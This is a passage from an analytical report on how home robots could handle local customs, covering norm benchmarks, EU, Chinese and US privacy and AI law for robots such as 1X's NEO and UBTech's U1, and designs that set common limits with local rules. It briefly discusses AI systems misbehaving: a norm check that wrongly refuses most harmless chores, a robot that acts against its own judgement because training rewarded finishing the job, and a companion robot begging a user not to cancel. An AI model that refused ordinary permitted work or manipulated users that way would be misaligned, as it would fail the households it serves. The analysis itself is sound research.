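None of the three ASIMOV benchmarks, as their developers describe them, is designed to let the right answer differ between societies. In the original benchmark, the answer can depend on the setting and the robot's job, as with the chainsaw. A developer could add a country to the context, but each case would still have one label, and someone would have to collect new votes in that country to set it. ASIMOV-2.0 and ASIMOV-Agentic mainly concern injuries, physical limits and whether a task is possible. A single answer is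 usually appropriate for these questions, since hot coffee, for example, burns a child in any country. *ARC* makes a related criticism, that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site.

The ability to ask for help is the part most relevant to local norms, since a robot that is unsure about a custom could ask the family. But it would ask only if it noticed that it was unsure, so a robot that has learned that guests walk straight in will not ask whether to knock.

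*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested how often six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused four unsafe instructions while controlling a real two-armed robot. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. An object feels no pain, so an objection to cutting it up has to rest on what the act means to people or what it might lead to. The right answer could well vary with the setting. Some Japanese temples hold memorial services for old dolls, while a toy manufacturer may cut dolls up to test them. The benchmark counts refusals and does not account for where the robot is.

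### Recognising a local norm

In *NormAd*, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell what a particular society finds acceptable. They gave the models about 2,600 written descriptions of everyday etiquette from 75 countries and asked whether the behaviour in each was socially acceptable. Sometimes they also provided the relevant norm, and sometimes only the country and a more abstract value.

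When the models were given the norm, the best was right slightly less than 82% of the time, compared with more than 95% for people. When they were given only the country and an abstract value, their accuracy fell below 60%, while people stayed above 90%. The models also did better on English-speaking cultures than on those of the Global South.

The easier condition, in which the prompt states the rule, is close to the situation of a robot with a local constitution. Even then, the best model misjudged nearly one case in five. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but the results suggest that writing down the rule solves only part of the problem. A robot given the rule that people take off their shoes indoors, for example, still has to decide whether the rule covers a neighbour standing on the balcony or a paramedic in the hallway.

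*VideoNorms* (2025) uses clips from American and Chinese television instead of written descriptions. It contains more than 1,000 clip-norm pairs. For each pair, models have to classify whether the people in the clip follow or break the norm, and identify the words or gestures that show it. An AI model drafted the answers, and trained annotators corrected them. The tested models did worse on violations than on compliance, worse on Chinese clips than on American ones, and worse at citing non-verbal evidence than at citing speech. A home robot would depend heavily on non-verbal evidence, because an uncomfortable person may step back or fall silent without saying why. Television is an imperfect source, though, since writers often have characters break norms for dramatic or comic effect.

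*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on still images from 16 countries. It turned norms from three text benchmarks, including *NormAd*, into 3,272 pairs of images. The images in each pair differ only in the detail relevant to the norm. In a Japanese example, a guest gives the host a plate decorated with four fish in one picture and three in the other. Four can give offence because it sounds like the word for death in Japanese, while three has no particular meaning.

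A model receives one image at a time, along with the country, and must classify the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models classified correctly with three kinds of input.

| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Average of 12 leading models |
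|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.3% | 22.7% | 18.5% |
| Image and written description | 32.7% | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| Written description only | 40.8% | 45.3% | 32.4% |

Of the 21 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on images alone. The models did worst on violations and neutral behaviour, and on countries of the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya. Newer models now exist, and *Inspect Robots* used several of them.

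Replacing the image with a description improved the scores considerably, so part of the difficulty is seeing the relevant detail. But the best model still failed on more than half of the pairs, and Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the harder problem. The descriptions may also make the models look better than they are. A description that mentions that there are four fish already includes the detail that matters, whereas a robot's camera also shows the tablecloth, the wrapping paper and the cat, and the robot must work out which detail is relevant.

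The researchers recruited 212 people from the 16 countries to check the images, and three people assessed each pair. The labels are therefore much more informative about local norms than those of the ASIMOV benchmark, and the right answer can differ by country. Pairs stayed in the benchmark only if most annotators agreed on the labels and the images passed other checks, so local people would presumably score far higher than the models. However, this filter also removed norms on which people in the same country disagree, so a robot could score 100% and still not know what to do when a family disagrees about the bathroom door.

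An image generator produced about 65% of the images, editing software altered another 28%, and about 7% are real photographs. The researchers had difficulty finding real photographs that showed the norms. A robot learning from ordinary web images would have the same difficulty, since people seldom photograph a custom and label it as one.

Training can help somewhat. Yerukola and colleagues generated 64,000 images with explanations, using norms from an existing database of cultural knowledge. After training on them, a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, improved from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash. A larger version improved from 19.6% to 26.7%. It is encouraging that small models that could run on a robot without an internet connection can catch up with a much larger one, but both models still failed on more than 70% of the pairs.

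### From judging a scene to acting in it

In all three benchmarks, someone has already noticed that a norm might apply and asked about it. A robot doing chores has to notice this for itself. If its owner tells it to wrap four plates as a present for a Japanese friend, it has to realise that the number could matter. The question in *NormViz* also names the country, but a robot in a home would have to know whether to apply the norms of the country it is in, those of the owner or those of the friend.

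Some norms apply to the way the robot moves, and a check on written instructions cannot enforce them. *NormViz* includes the norm that people should not leave chopsticks standing in food. In Japan, chopsticks standing upright in rice remind people of an offering to the dead. If the planner tells the action model to serve rice with chopsticks, the instruction breaks no rule and passes the check. But the action model might then stand the chopsticks in the rice because that is an easy place to put them. To prevent this, the system would have to predict the result of the movement, or watch the camera image and intervene in time. Either way, it would have to make the kind of visual judgement that models usually got wrong in *NormViz*.

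The benchmarks also test norms for people's behaviour, which may not fit a robot. Someone who reads a stranger's letter is being rude, but a robot that reads it may also be sending a picture to its manufacturer. On the other hand, a family might not care whether a robot sits down before the grandfather does. Norms collected from etiquette guides cannot settle such cases.

Mistaken refusals would also be more common than a benchmark score suggests, because most household actions are harmless. Suppose a robot considers 200 actions a day, two of which would break a norm, and its check judges both kinds of action correctly 87.7% of the time, the best constitution's score in normal mode. Each day the check would catch about 1.8 of the two violations, but it would also wrongly stop about 24 of the 198 harmless actions. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and the family would probably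 turn the check off. A robot should make fewer mistakes than this in practice, since putting away a spoon is easier to judge than a benchmark question. But a high score on difficult questions does not measure how often the robot would refuse ordinary chores.

Finally, a model can judge correctly and still act wrongly, as the models in the *RobotValues* test often did. A robot might classify a picture of someone barging into a bathroom as rude, then barge into one itself because its training rewarded finishing the job.

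Researchers could measure this gap by having a robot do the same chores in realistic homes in several countries, with and without local rules in its prompt. Local residents would judge what the robot did, and the researchers would record each person's judgement instead of only the majority's. This would be slower and more expensive than scoring pictures, but it would also test physical details such as how the robot handles chopsticks.

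## The same home robot under European, Chinese and American law

A manufacturer can choose which household customs its robot follows, but it has to obey the law wherever it sells the robot. 1X's NEO, with its cameras, microphones and remote operators, is a useful example.

Few households can have a NEO yet. Salvador reports that 1X is still taking pre-orders and treats its delivery dates as plans. According to SMARTmania, 1X employees had priority for the first robots, some American customers should receive theirs by the end of 2026, and the rest will wait longer. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, gives a price of $20,000, or $499 a month. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the $200 deposit buys only a place on a waiting list, with no promised delivery date. Sales abroad are not due before 2027, so the application of European and Chinese law to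 NEO is still hypothetical.

However, remote operation in homes has already begun. ekriti.gr's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα* describes a San Francisco cleaning service from the start-up Tau Robotics, which charges $30 for up to an hour with a robot. A trained operator steers each robot throughout and sees the home through its cameras.

### A guest in the picture

Suppose a friend, who has agreed to none of this, comes to dinner while a 1X employee is steering NEO through the washing-up.

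The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, but Article 2 exempts what individuals do purely within their own household, so the host may have no duties under it. According to Recital 18, companies that supply the means for such activities are not exempt. 1X would therefore need a legal ground under Article 6 to handle images of each person at the table. Its contract with the owner could justify some use of the owner's data, but the guest has no contract, so 1X would need either the guest's consent or a legitimate interest that the guest's own interests don't override. It would also have to tell the guest who was collecting the images and why, and a change in the colour of NEO's lights does not convey this.

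Article 72 of China's Personal Information Protection Law also exempts household affairs. The law is stricter for companies than the GDPR in that Article 13 lists nothing like a general legitimate interest among the grounds for processing personal data. 1X would probably need the guest's consent, or a parent's consent for a child under 14. The host is also subject to China's Civil Code, and Article 1033 forbids filming another person's private activities or the private parts of their body without consent. If the robot filmed the guest in the bathroom, the host could be liable even if the images never left the flat.

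The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it accused Ring, which makes home cameras, of giving staff such free access to customers' videos that one employee watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. A robot maker that promised to blur people and didn't would risk a similar case.

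State laws add more specific duties. Section 632 of California's Penal Code forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, so NEO's microphones could create more legal risk at dinner than its cameras. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue if it doesn't. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports that Sony could not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because of this law, since Aibo recognises family members' faces.

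1X has published little about how it would meet these duties. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visitors, customers' contact and payment details and job applicants, but does not specifically address video from the robot or remote sessions. The terms that buyers must accept at purchase may cover these. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better as the owner gives up more data. The owner's choice also affects guests' data, but guests cannot change it.

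Consent also doesn't stop images from spreading. SMARTmania reports that in 2020, test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed testers' homes for AI training, with the testers' consent. Contract workers in Venezuela, hired to label the pictures, then shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The vacuum's maker and the labelling company said this broke their contracts. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that courts and police can demand stored footage, and that undoing a model's training on someone's data is virtually impossible. That weakens the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, since 1X could delete a video and keep a model that had learned from it.

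### An operator in another country

1X's operators work in the United States, so a remote session in Paris or Shanghai would show the inside of a home to someone abroad.

The GDPR allows transfers of personal data out of Europe only under the conditions in Chapter V. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats remote viewing as a transfer when one company gives another access, even if nobody saves a copy. An American company could receive the images if it had certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in 2023. Otherwise it would usually sign the Commission's standard contract clauses. If it collected images directly from people in the home, this would not count as a transfer under the guidelines, but the GDPR would still apply to the company.

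China's law requires more. Under Article 39, a company must tell people who will receive their personal information abroad and for what purpose, then get their separate consent to send it. The government's 2024 rules on cross-border data waive some formalities when a customer's own contract requires the transfer. This waiver might cover the owner who booked the session, but not the guest. Video of home life will often include sensitive information, for example about health or young children. To send such information abroad, a company generally needs a standard contract or a certificate if it covers fewer than 10,000 people in a year, and a government security assessment if it covers 10,000 or more. With three people in each home, about 3,300 robots would reach that limit.

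American law has no general rule against sending images abroad, but it restricts access from China and a few other countries. Under a 2025 Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202), a deal that gives a Chinese company access to biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 Americans may be illegal or require special security measures. A Chinese robot may also be kept out of the American market, which foreign humanoids have needed "conditional approval" from the Department of War to enter since July 2026, according to Inc. Russia.

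The simplest way to comply would be to hire operators in each country. Because the model picks up its operators' habits, data law could then make the robot's manners more local, although legislators didn't design it for that. The effect would disappear if 1X pooled all the sessions without labelling where each took place.

### A companion that reads moods

China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) describes the U1, a lifelike humanoid that the Chinese company UBTech unveiled in June. Prices start at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), and UBTech had more than 13,000 pre-orders by early July, with deliveries due to begin in September. The company claims that the robot recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. Infobae reports that it does this by analysing the person's voice and facial expressions, and that UBTech markets it for homes, reception desks, education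 and elder care. Whether the law allows the U1 to read emotions depends on the country and the setting.

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Article 5 has banned it in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025, even with consent, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is legal but "high-risk", so the maker will have to manage risks, document the system and show that it is accurate. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027. AI built into products with their own safety laws has until 2 August 2028. Article 111 largely exempts models already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design changes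 significantly.

Under one of these duties, in Article 10, training data must reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. One reason, given in Recital 44, is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. UBTech's 90% figure means little unless we know whose faces the company tested. A robot trained on Chinese faces might misread a Finnish widow's silence as sadness and keep trying to cheer her up.

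Recital 18 of the Act excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, from emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. On its *NEO* order page, 1X promises that the robot "understands and responds to human gestures and expressions". NEO could stop when someone raises a hand without coming under the rules on emotion recognition, but it would probably come under them if it inferred that the person was angry.

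Chinese law has no similar ban for workplaces or schools. The Personal Information Protection Law classes biometric and health information as sensitive, so a company that relies on consent to process it must get separate consent under Article 29. Under China's rules on human-like AI services, described next, providers are also expected to notice extreme distress and respond to it. Chinese law therefore treats inferring emotions partly as a safety measure, while European law treats it mainly as a danger.

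In America, the rules on reading emotions vary by state and profession. The Illinois biometric law might not cover a robot that reads a mood without recognising the person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that face data which could not identify anyone fell outside the law. But a 2025 Illinois law on therapy forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states.

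| Setting | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private home | Legal; the maker's high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Legal, usually with separate consent | Generally legal; Illinois may require a written release |
| Care home, residents | Legal; the home must tell them | Legal, usually with separate consent | Generally legal, subject to state law |
| Care home or reception desk, staff | Banned except for medical or safety reasons | No specific ban | No federal ban |
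| School | Banned except for medical or safety reasons | No specific ban; a parent must consent for children under 14 | No federal ban |
| Therapy | Medical exception possible | No specific ban | Licensed therapists in Illinois may not use it |

A care home in Lyon could therefore let a U1 read a resident's mood but not the mood of the nurse beside her. The robot would have to tell them apart, or stop reading moods whenever staff came in. The rule is less clear when the nurse works in a family's flat. The flat is then her workplace, but Article 2 of the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

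The same gap affects guests. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required whoever deploys an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out private users, so a care home must tell visitors that the robot is reading their faces, but a family hosting a dinner does not have to.

UBTech says the U1 processes conversations and personal data entirely inside the robot and does not share them with outside servers. If that is true, it would help the company under all three legal systems. Under the GDPR, the company would have far fewer duties over data it never received. China's 2025 measures on facial recognition already require face data to stay on the device unless the person separately consents or another law provides otherwise. An Illinois appeals court ruled in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) that Apple did not possess biometric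 data that stayed on users' phones. But on-device processing does not avoid the AI Act's ban, which applies to the inference wherever it is computed.

### Selling company

UBTech describes the U1 as an "emotional companionship" device and says its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". China Daily links this to a non-binding initiative that two industry bodies issued in July. The binding rules are the Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services, in force since 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the start date approached.

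The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, which the U1 appears to do. Providers must make clear that users are dealing with AI, must not aim to make them dependent, and must give them a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. The draft of December 2025 also proposed a ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives. That matters for the U1 because, as Infobae notes, buyers can choose its facial features. A son might order one with his late father's face to keep his mother company. It might comfort her, or it might keep her from accepting that her husband is dead.

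The EU has no separate law on companion robots. Article 50 of the AI Act requires a system that talks to people to disclose that it is AI unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Most people would know that the U1 is AI, because its skin is cold and its early testers waited up to ten seconds for answers. Someone with dementia might not, and under recital 132 makers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Article 5 also bans AI that exploits such vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. A robot that begged a lonely man not to cancel his subscription could break that rule, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely.

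American rules again come mainly from the states. New York's law on AI companions requires companies to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's 2026 law on companion chatbots also requires such a procedure, but it requires three-hour reminders only for users the company knows to be minors. Because the U1's battery lasts two to four hours, a Chinese user would hear one or two reminders per charge, while a New Yorker would hear the opening reminder and at most one more.

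NEO might count as a companion too. 1X calls its voice feature "Companion", and Jang and colleagues say that it remembers earlier conversations. California exempts simple voice assistants, but not those that sustain a relationship over many conversations. The companion laws guard against users mistaking a machine for a person. If a 1X employee spoke through NEO during a remote session, however, a reminder that the user was talking to a machine would be false, and a grandmother confiding in the robot might need to know that a person was listening.

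### What the designer can switch, and what remains

Many of these rules can become settings. A designer can turn off mood reading for staff in Europe, set the interval between reminders to two hours in China and three in New York, and require a signed release before face recognition starts in Illinois. These settings should depend on the robot's location because the laws apply mainly by place, even though earlier sections found that country is a poor guide to what a household wants. A Chinese family in Chicago, for example, needs the Illinois settings. Other duties, such as weighing a guest's interests, can't be reduced to settings because they require judgement.

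The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer than the other laws to regulating manners. Its safety requirements cover psychological stress from working alongside a machine as well as injury from contact with it. Machines that learn and act with some autonomy must also respond to people "adequately and appropriately", in words, gestures or movement. The regulation does not define what is appropriate in a kitchen in Naples or Helsinki. It may not even apply to NEO, because Article 2 excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Regulators may well disagree, though, with a maker who calls a robot that can carry 25 kilograms a household appliance. Technical standards could give more detail, but *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety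 standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is developing.

These laws don't cover whom the robot should greet first, whether it should leave the room when a guest starts to cry, or whether it should obey a grandfather over his daughter. China has written one family custom into Article 18 of its law on the rights of the elderly, under which relatives who live apart from an older person must visit or send greetings often. The article doesn't specify whether a call through a robot counts, and it doesn't give either the parent or the child authority over the robot.

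Lawful behaviour can also be rude. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* explains that the company's demonstration robot carries a QR code that links to information about what it records. This is sensible at a trade fair, but a host who asked an old friend to scan a robot before dinner might offend her. In Illinois, the host might even need the friend's signature if the robot recognised faces. Many hosts would find it more polite to switch the robot off. A robot that offered to do this when the doorbell rang would satisfy both the law and the guest, but the owner's elderly mother would then have to wait for help until the guest left.

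The law sometimes allows what a family would condemn. An owner can personally steer NEO from anywhere in the world, so a son in Berlin could move it around his mother's flat in Munich and look at whatever he liked. The household exemption might free him from the GDPR. German law on privacy and secret recordings could still protect her, but she might never bring a case against her own son. Other mothers would welcome such remote visits, and the law would treat them the same way as unwelcome ones. The Korean legal scholar Park Jeong-in (박정인) argues that stronger consent rules are not enough for home robots and calls for limits on constant surveillance and safeguards for people who are not the robot's users. Such limits would protect a mother who objects to the visits, but might also prevent some that another mother would welcome.

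The law can also forbid things that the people it protects would accept. The AI Act would bar a robot in a French care home from reading nurses' moods, even if all the nurses agreed to it so that the robot could stay out of their way on bad days. The ban makes sense because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

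## Common limits with local rules inside them

The laws leave most household manners, and much of the power relatives hold over one another, to the manufacturer and the family. One proposal for these matters is to give the robot a few limits that apply everywhere and let local rules decide the rest. In every country, for example, the robot would refuse to hold down an adult who can make her own decisions, but each household would decide whether it knocks before entering a room.

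*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes a similar structure for AI systems in general. A moral threshold at the universal level blocks unacceptable lessons, arguments and outside instructions, while the system learns at the local level how much weight a community gives to different considerations. A robot built this way could learn a care home's routines but would reject the lesson that residents' privacy doesn't matter.

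The framework seems too strict in requiring the threshold to keep out norms that nobody can justify except by their local or subjective origins. Taken literally, that could exclude the harmless Japanese custom of not giving things in fours. A defender could say the custom follows from a general duty not to upset guests, but a reason that broad would let in almost any custom. It is simpler to let a custom stand unless it breaks one of the common limits.

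### Three designs compared

A manufacturer could instead sell one behaviour worldwide, or train a separate model for each society.

| | One behaviour worldwide | A model for each society | Common limits and local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One set, which favours the places it came from | Demonstrations and ratings from every society | One set, plus local rules and people to check them |
| Cost | Lowest | Highest, and much of it recurs with each update | Rules are cheap to edit but need checking |
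| Safety testing | Once per update | In full for every model | The limits once, then again wherever a local rule could conflict with them |
| When the owner moves | Nothing changes | The robot needs another model or keeps a foreign one | Legal settings change and household rules can stay |

Separate models add the most work in safety testing. If a robot completes n trials without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Separate models for 20 countries would need about 60,000 trials, and a major update could mean starting again. A single model with 20 sets of local rules might need the 3,000 plus, say, 100 trials for each set, or 5,000 in all. The extra trials are needed because a harmless-looking rule, such as never entering an occupied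 bathroom, can be dangerous in an emergency unless one of the common limits overrides it.

The difference in cost between giving each society its own model and adding local rules to a shared one may be smaller than this suggests. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that teaching a language model a community's norms probably doesn't require a prohibitive amount of data if the data are good. A society's model could then start as a copy of a shared one. Local rules may also need some training. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. They expect developers to teach implicit norms by changing the network itself, which is slow and expensive.

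A robot might also learn local norms without retraining by keeping notes. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested this with small language models in simulated conversations, using 1,264 scenarios from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. After each conversation, a second model scored whether the learner had followed the relevant norm. One version of the learner then wrote down a lesson, such as presenting business cards with both hands, and looked it up in later conversations. Over repeated conversations, writing lessons after each one worked better than updating the memory at every turn, and the lessons carried over to other scenarios.

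Notes like these take few resources, and a family could read or delete them. However, the main test repeated the same scenarios, so the learner could look up its last attempt at each one. A home also has no judge that already has the right answer. Local reviewers rated 96% of a sample of the scenarios plausible and acceptable but only 90% free of stereotypes. Most of the scenarios they flagged concerned the roles of Japanese women, and a home robot should not learn such stereotypes.

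Suppose a family moves from Osaka to Lyon with its robot. A robot with the same norms worldwide would behave as before, which would suit the family if they liked how it behaved. If each country had its own model, the family would have to choose between a Japanese model that nobody has tested for France and a French one that would apply French norms to the family's Japanese grandmother. Under common limits with local rules, the robot could switch to French legal settings, keep the family's own rules and add a few for French guests. If the family sold the robot, its household rules should be erased, but the common limits would remain.

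The family's manners will also change, and a country label would not reflect those changes. In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat a speaker's culture as a changing mixture of national profiles, which their system updates after each remark and adjusts to the speaker's own style. In simulated conversations, this raised one model's overall social score from 3.56 to 3.80 and another's from 3.67 to 3.82. Scores for following social rules rose slightly for the first model and fell slightly for the second. The method is also limited to conversation, and a robot that blended a bow with a kiss on the cheek would probably please nobody in Lyon or Osaka.

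### Where the common limits could come from

A manufacturer that writes the limits alone would impose its own morality on its customers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for a way to avoid this. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's point that reasonable people hold conflicting moral beliefs. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it. Gabriel therefore asks which AI principles people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality.

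One source of common limits is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. One family might forbid a robot to hit anyone because life is sacred, and another because violence causes suffering, but the robot can follow the rule without being given either reason.

Such a consensus could exist within a single society, and AI could follow each society's own principles of justice. Gabriel gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Some practices are oppressive even where most people support them. Decent groups with different moralities come into conflict, so they need some shared principles. And advanced AI may be hard to divide by country. The third reason is weaker for home robots because a manufacturer can change many settings for each country, although every robot would still share one trained model.

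Human rights are the most promising candidate for a worldwide consensus. Gabriel cites scholars who find support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Protection from violence and bodily interference is among the most widely accepted rights, and it could justify a limit on robots restraining people. But rights of this kind only rule actions out, so they don't settle what a robot should do at the bathroom door. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a household robot.

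A review of 84 published codes of AI ethics found that they converge on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. Gabriel doubts that this convergence amounts to a consensus, because these words mean different things in different codes. Two families could both endorse privacy but disagree about whether an unmarried daughter is entitled to privacy from her father.

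Fair procedures are another source of common limits. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and to avoid actions that benefit nobody. He is less sure that they would insist on human control and priority for the worst off. In a shared home, a principle of human control would also leave open which person controls the robot. People could instead vote on principles, which would give the result a legitimacy that no philosopher's argument has, but a majority could vote for a practice that the limits were meant to stop.

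*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. It considers the objection that this list is a product of the Western Enlightenment and concedes that any defence of it comes from within a tradition. It replies that each item can be judged against something other than popular opinion. For instance, a claim can be checked against reality, but there is no comparable check for gender roles, which the floor leaves out.

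That is a good reason to include accuracy, but it also means the floor omits much of what a family member may need protection from. Where the law allowed it, a robot could read a woman's letters aloud to her brother, word for word, and still be accurate, competent, honest and lawful. A limit that protected her would need a moral argument as well as an external benchmark.

### Living together without agreeing

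Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think that looking for shared values is a mistake. In their account, societies work despite disagreements about fundamental values because courts, legislatures and manners keep those disagreements from escalating. They call the relevant standard appropriateness, a community's sense of what to do, say or wear in a given situation. It is often arbitrary and can change quickly. People maintain it largely by showing approval and disapproval.

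They also draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer to argue against a thin common morality. People don't experience their morality as a universal core with local rules added. Someone may be just as shocked by shoes on a prayer mat as by a lie, without knowing which of the two would also shock a foreigner. A manufacturer that protected only the core could therefore offend people deeply while believing it had left out nothing important.

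In practice, though, the proposal by Leibo and colleagues looks much like common limits with local rules. The company that supplies the base model would be responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities would adapt copies of the model to their own sense of what is appropriate. The safeguards would be justified if the people subject to them regarded them as legitimate, rather than by a shared moral truth. Leibo and colleagues do not list the safeguards. They ask whether a supplier should stop an extremist network from instructing its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and answer that it depends on the circumstances and the law. Someone must therefore still choose the limits, even if nobody claims that they are universal truths.

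Their theory does not treat local norms as automatically good. They point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and cite research showing that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding work more often than men, and agree to it more often. A robot that learned whom to ask for help by watching a family might always call the daughter to clear the table. This would be appropriate by local standards but would add to an unfair burden.

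The account is also less complete for homes than for other places. Leibo and colleagues concentrate on AI used as a tool or service, where the norms are those that apply between strangers. They say that what is appropriate within a family depends on the history of the people involved, and that one person can do much to change it. A home robot provides a service within a family, so it would have to handle both kinds of norm.

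### A robot at the door cannot give both answers

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways for an AI system to reflect people's different values. They use language models as their example but expect the definitions to extend to actions.

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A chatbot asked whether to knock in an emergency could explain the case for knocking and the case for going straight in. A robot outside the bathroom has to either knock or go in, and waiting while it lists the options is also a choice. The approach is more useful during setup, when the robot could present the reasonable options and ask the family to choose.

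A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. By the earlier estimates from the bathroom survey, about 65% of the American participants preferred that the robot enter at once. A robot matching this spread would enter at random 65% of the time. The chance that it did what a randomly chosen American participant preferred would be

0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545

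or about 55%, compared with 65% if it always entered. The person inside would also never know what to expect, which defeats the purpose of having a norm. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Knowing the spread of opinion could still help a robot predict what a visitor is likely to do.

A steerably pluralistic model, which can adopt a particular perspective on request, is the kind that suits a robot. Local rules are one way to steer it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that someone must decide which perspectives are allowed, and that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe.

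Common training methods may also make models less representative before anyone steers them. The researchers compared how language models and people answered an international opinion survey, measuring the distance between the two spreads of answers, where 0 means identical. Gemma 7B's distance from Japanese answers was 0.33 before alignment training and 0.51 after it, both larger than the 0.26 between American and Japanese answers. These models are old, and a poor match to a population's spread of answers doesn't prove that a model is hard to steer, but a manufacturer should test both how well a model matches and how easily it can be steered.

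Someone also has to decide which values a steerable robot follows. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts adapting a model to one user's values as steerable pluralism. The user of a personal chatbot is usually the person affected by what it does. But if a home robot's user is the father of the family, he could steer how it treats everyone else in the home.

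### A father, his daughter and her visitors

Suppose a widower owns the robot and lives with his 26-year-old daughter. He orders it to message him whenever she has a visitor, giving the visitor's name and how long they stayed. Local law allows this, and many people nearby would say a father is entitled to know.

Someone who believes that some rights apply everywhere would want the robot to refuse. The daughter is an adult, the visits are her own business, and her friends have not agreed to be reported either. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. Gabriel's argument that AI may need limits even against popular practices also supports refusal if the practice is oppressive. It is plainly oppressive if the daughter risks a beating or confinement because of a visit, and the robot would be helping to cause violence.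 The case is harder if her father is only curious.

Someone who puts respect for local custom first would have the robot obey the father. Knowing who comes to the house may be part of how he looks after his family, and his daughter may see it that way too. If a manufacturer on another continent, which has never met either of them, programmed the robot to refuse, it would be taking sides in a family matter based on its own society's ideas about independence. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a critique from anthropology, argues that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western ones. And if the robot refused, the father could install a camera instead.

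A defender of custom can add that quoting Article 12 doesn't settle the matter. The article protects family and home alongside privacy and forbids only arbitrary interference, and the father would deny that his interest is arbitrary. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that his interest outweighs hers.

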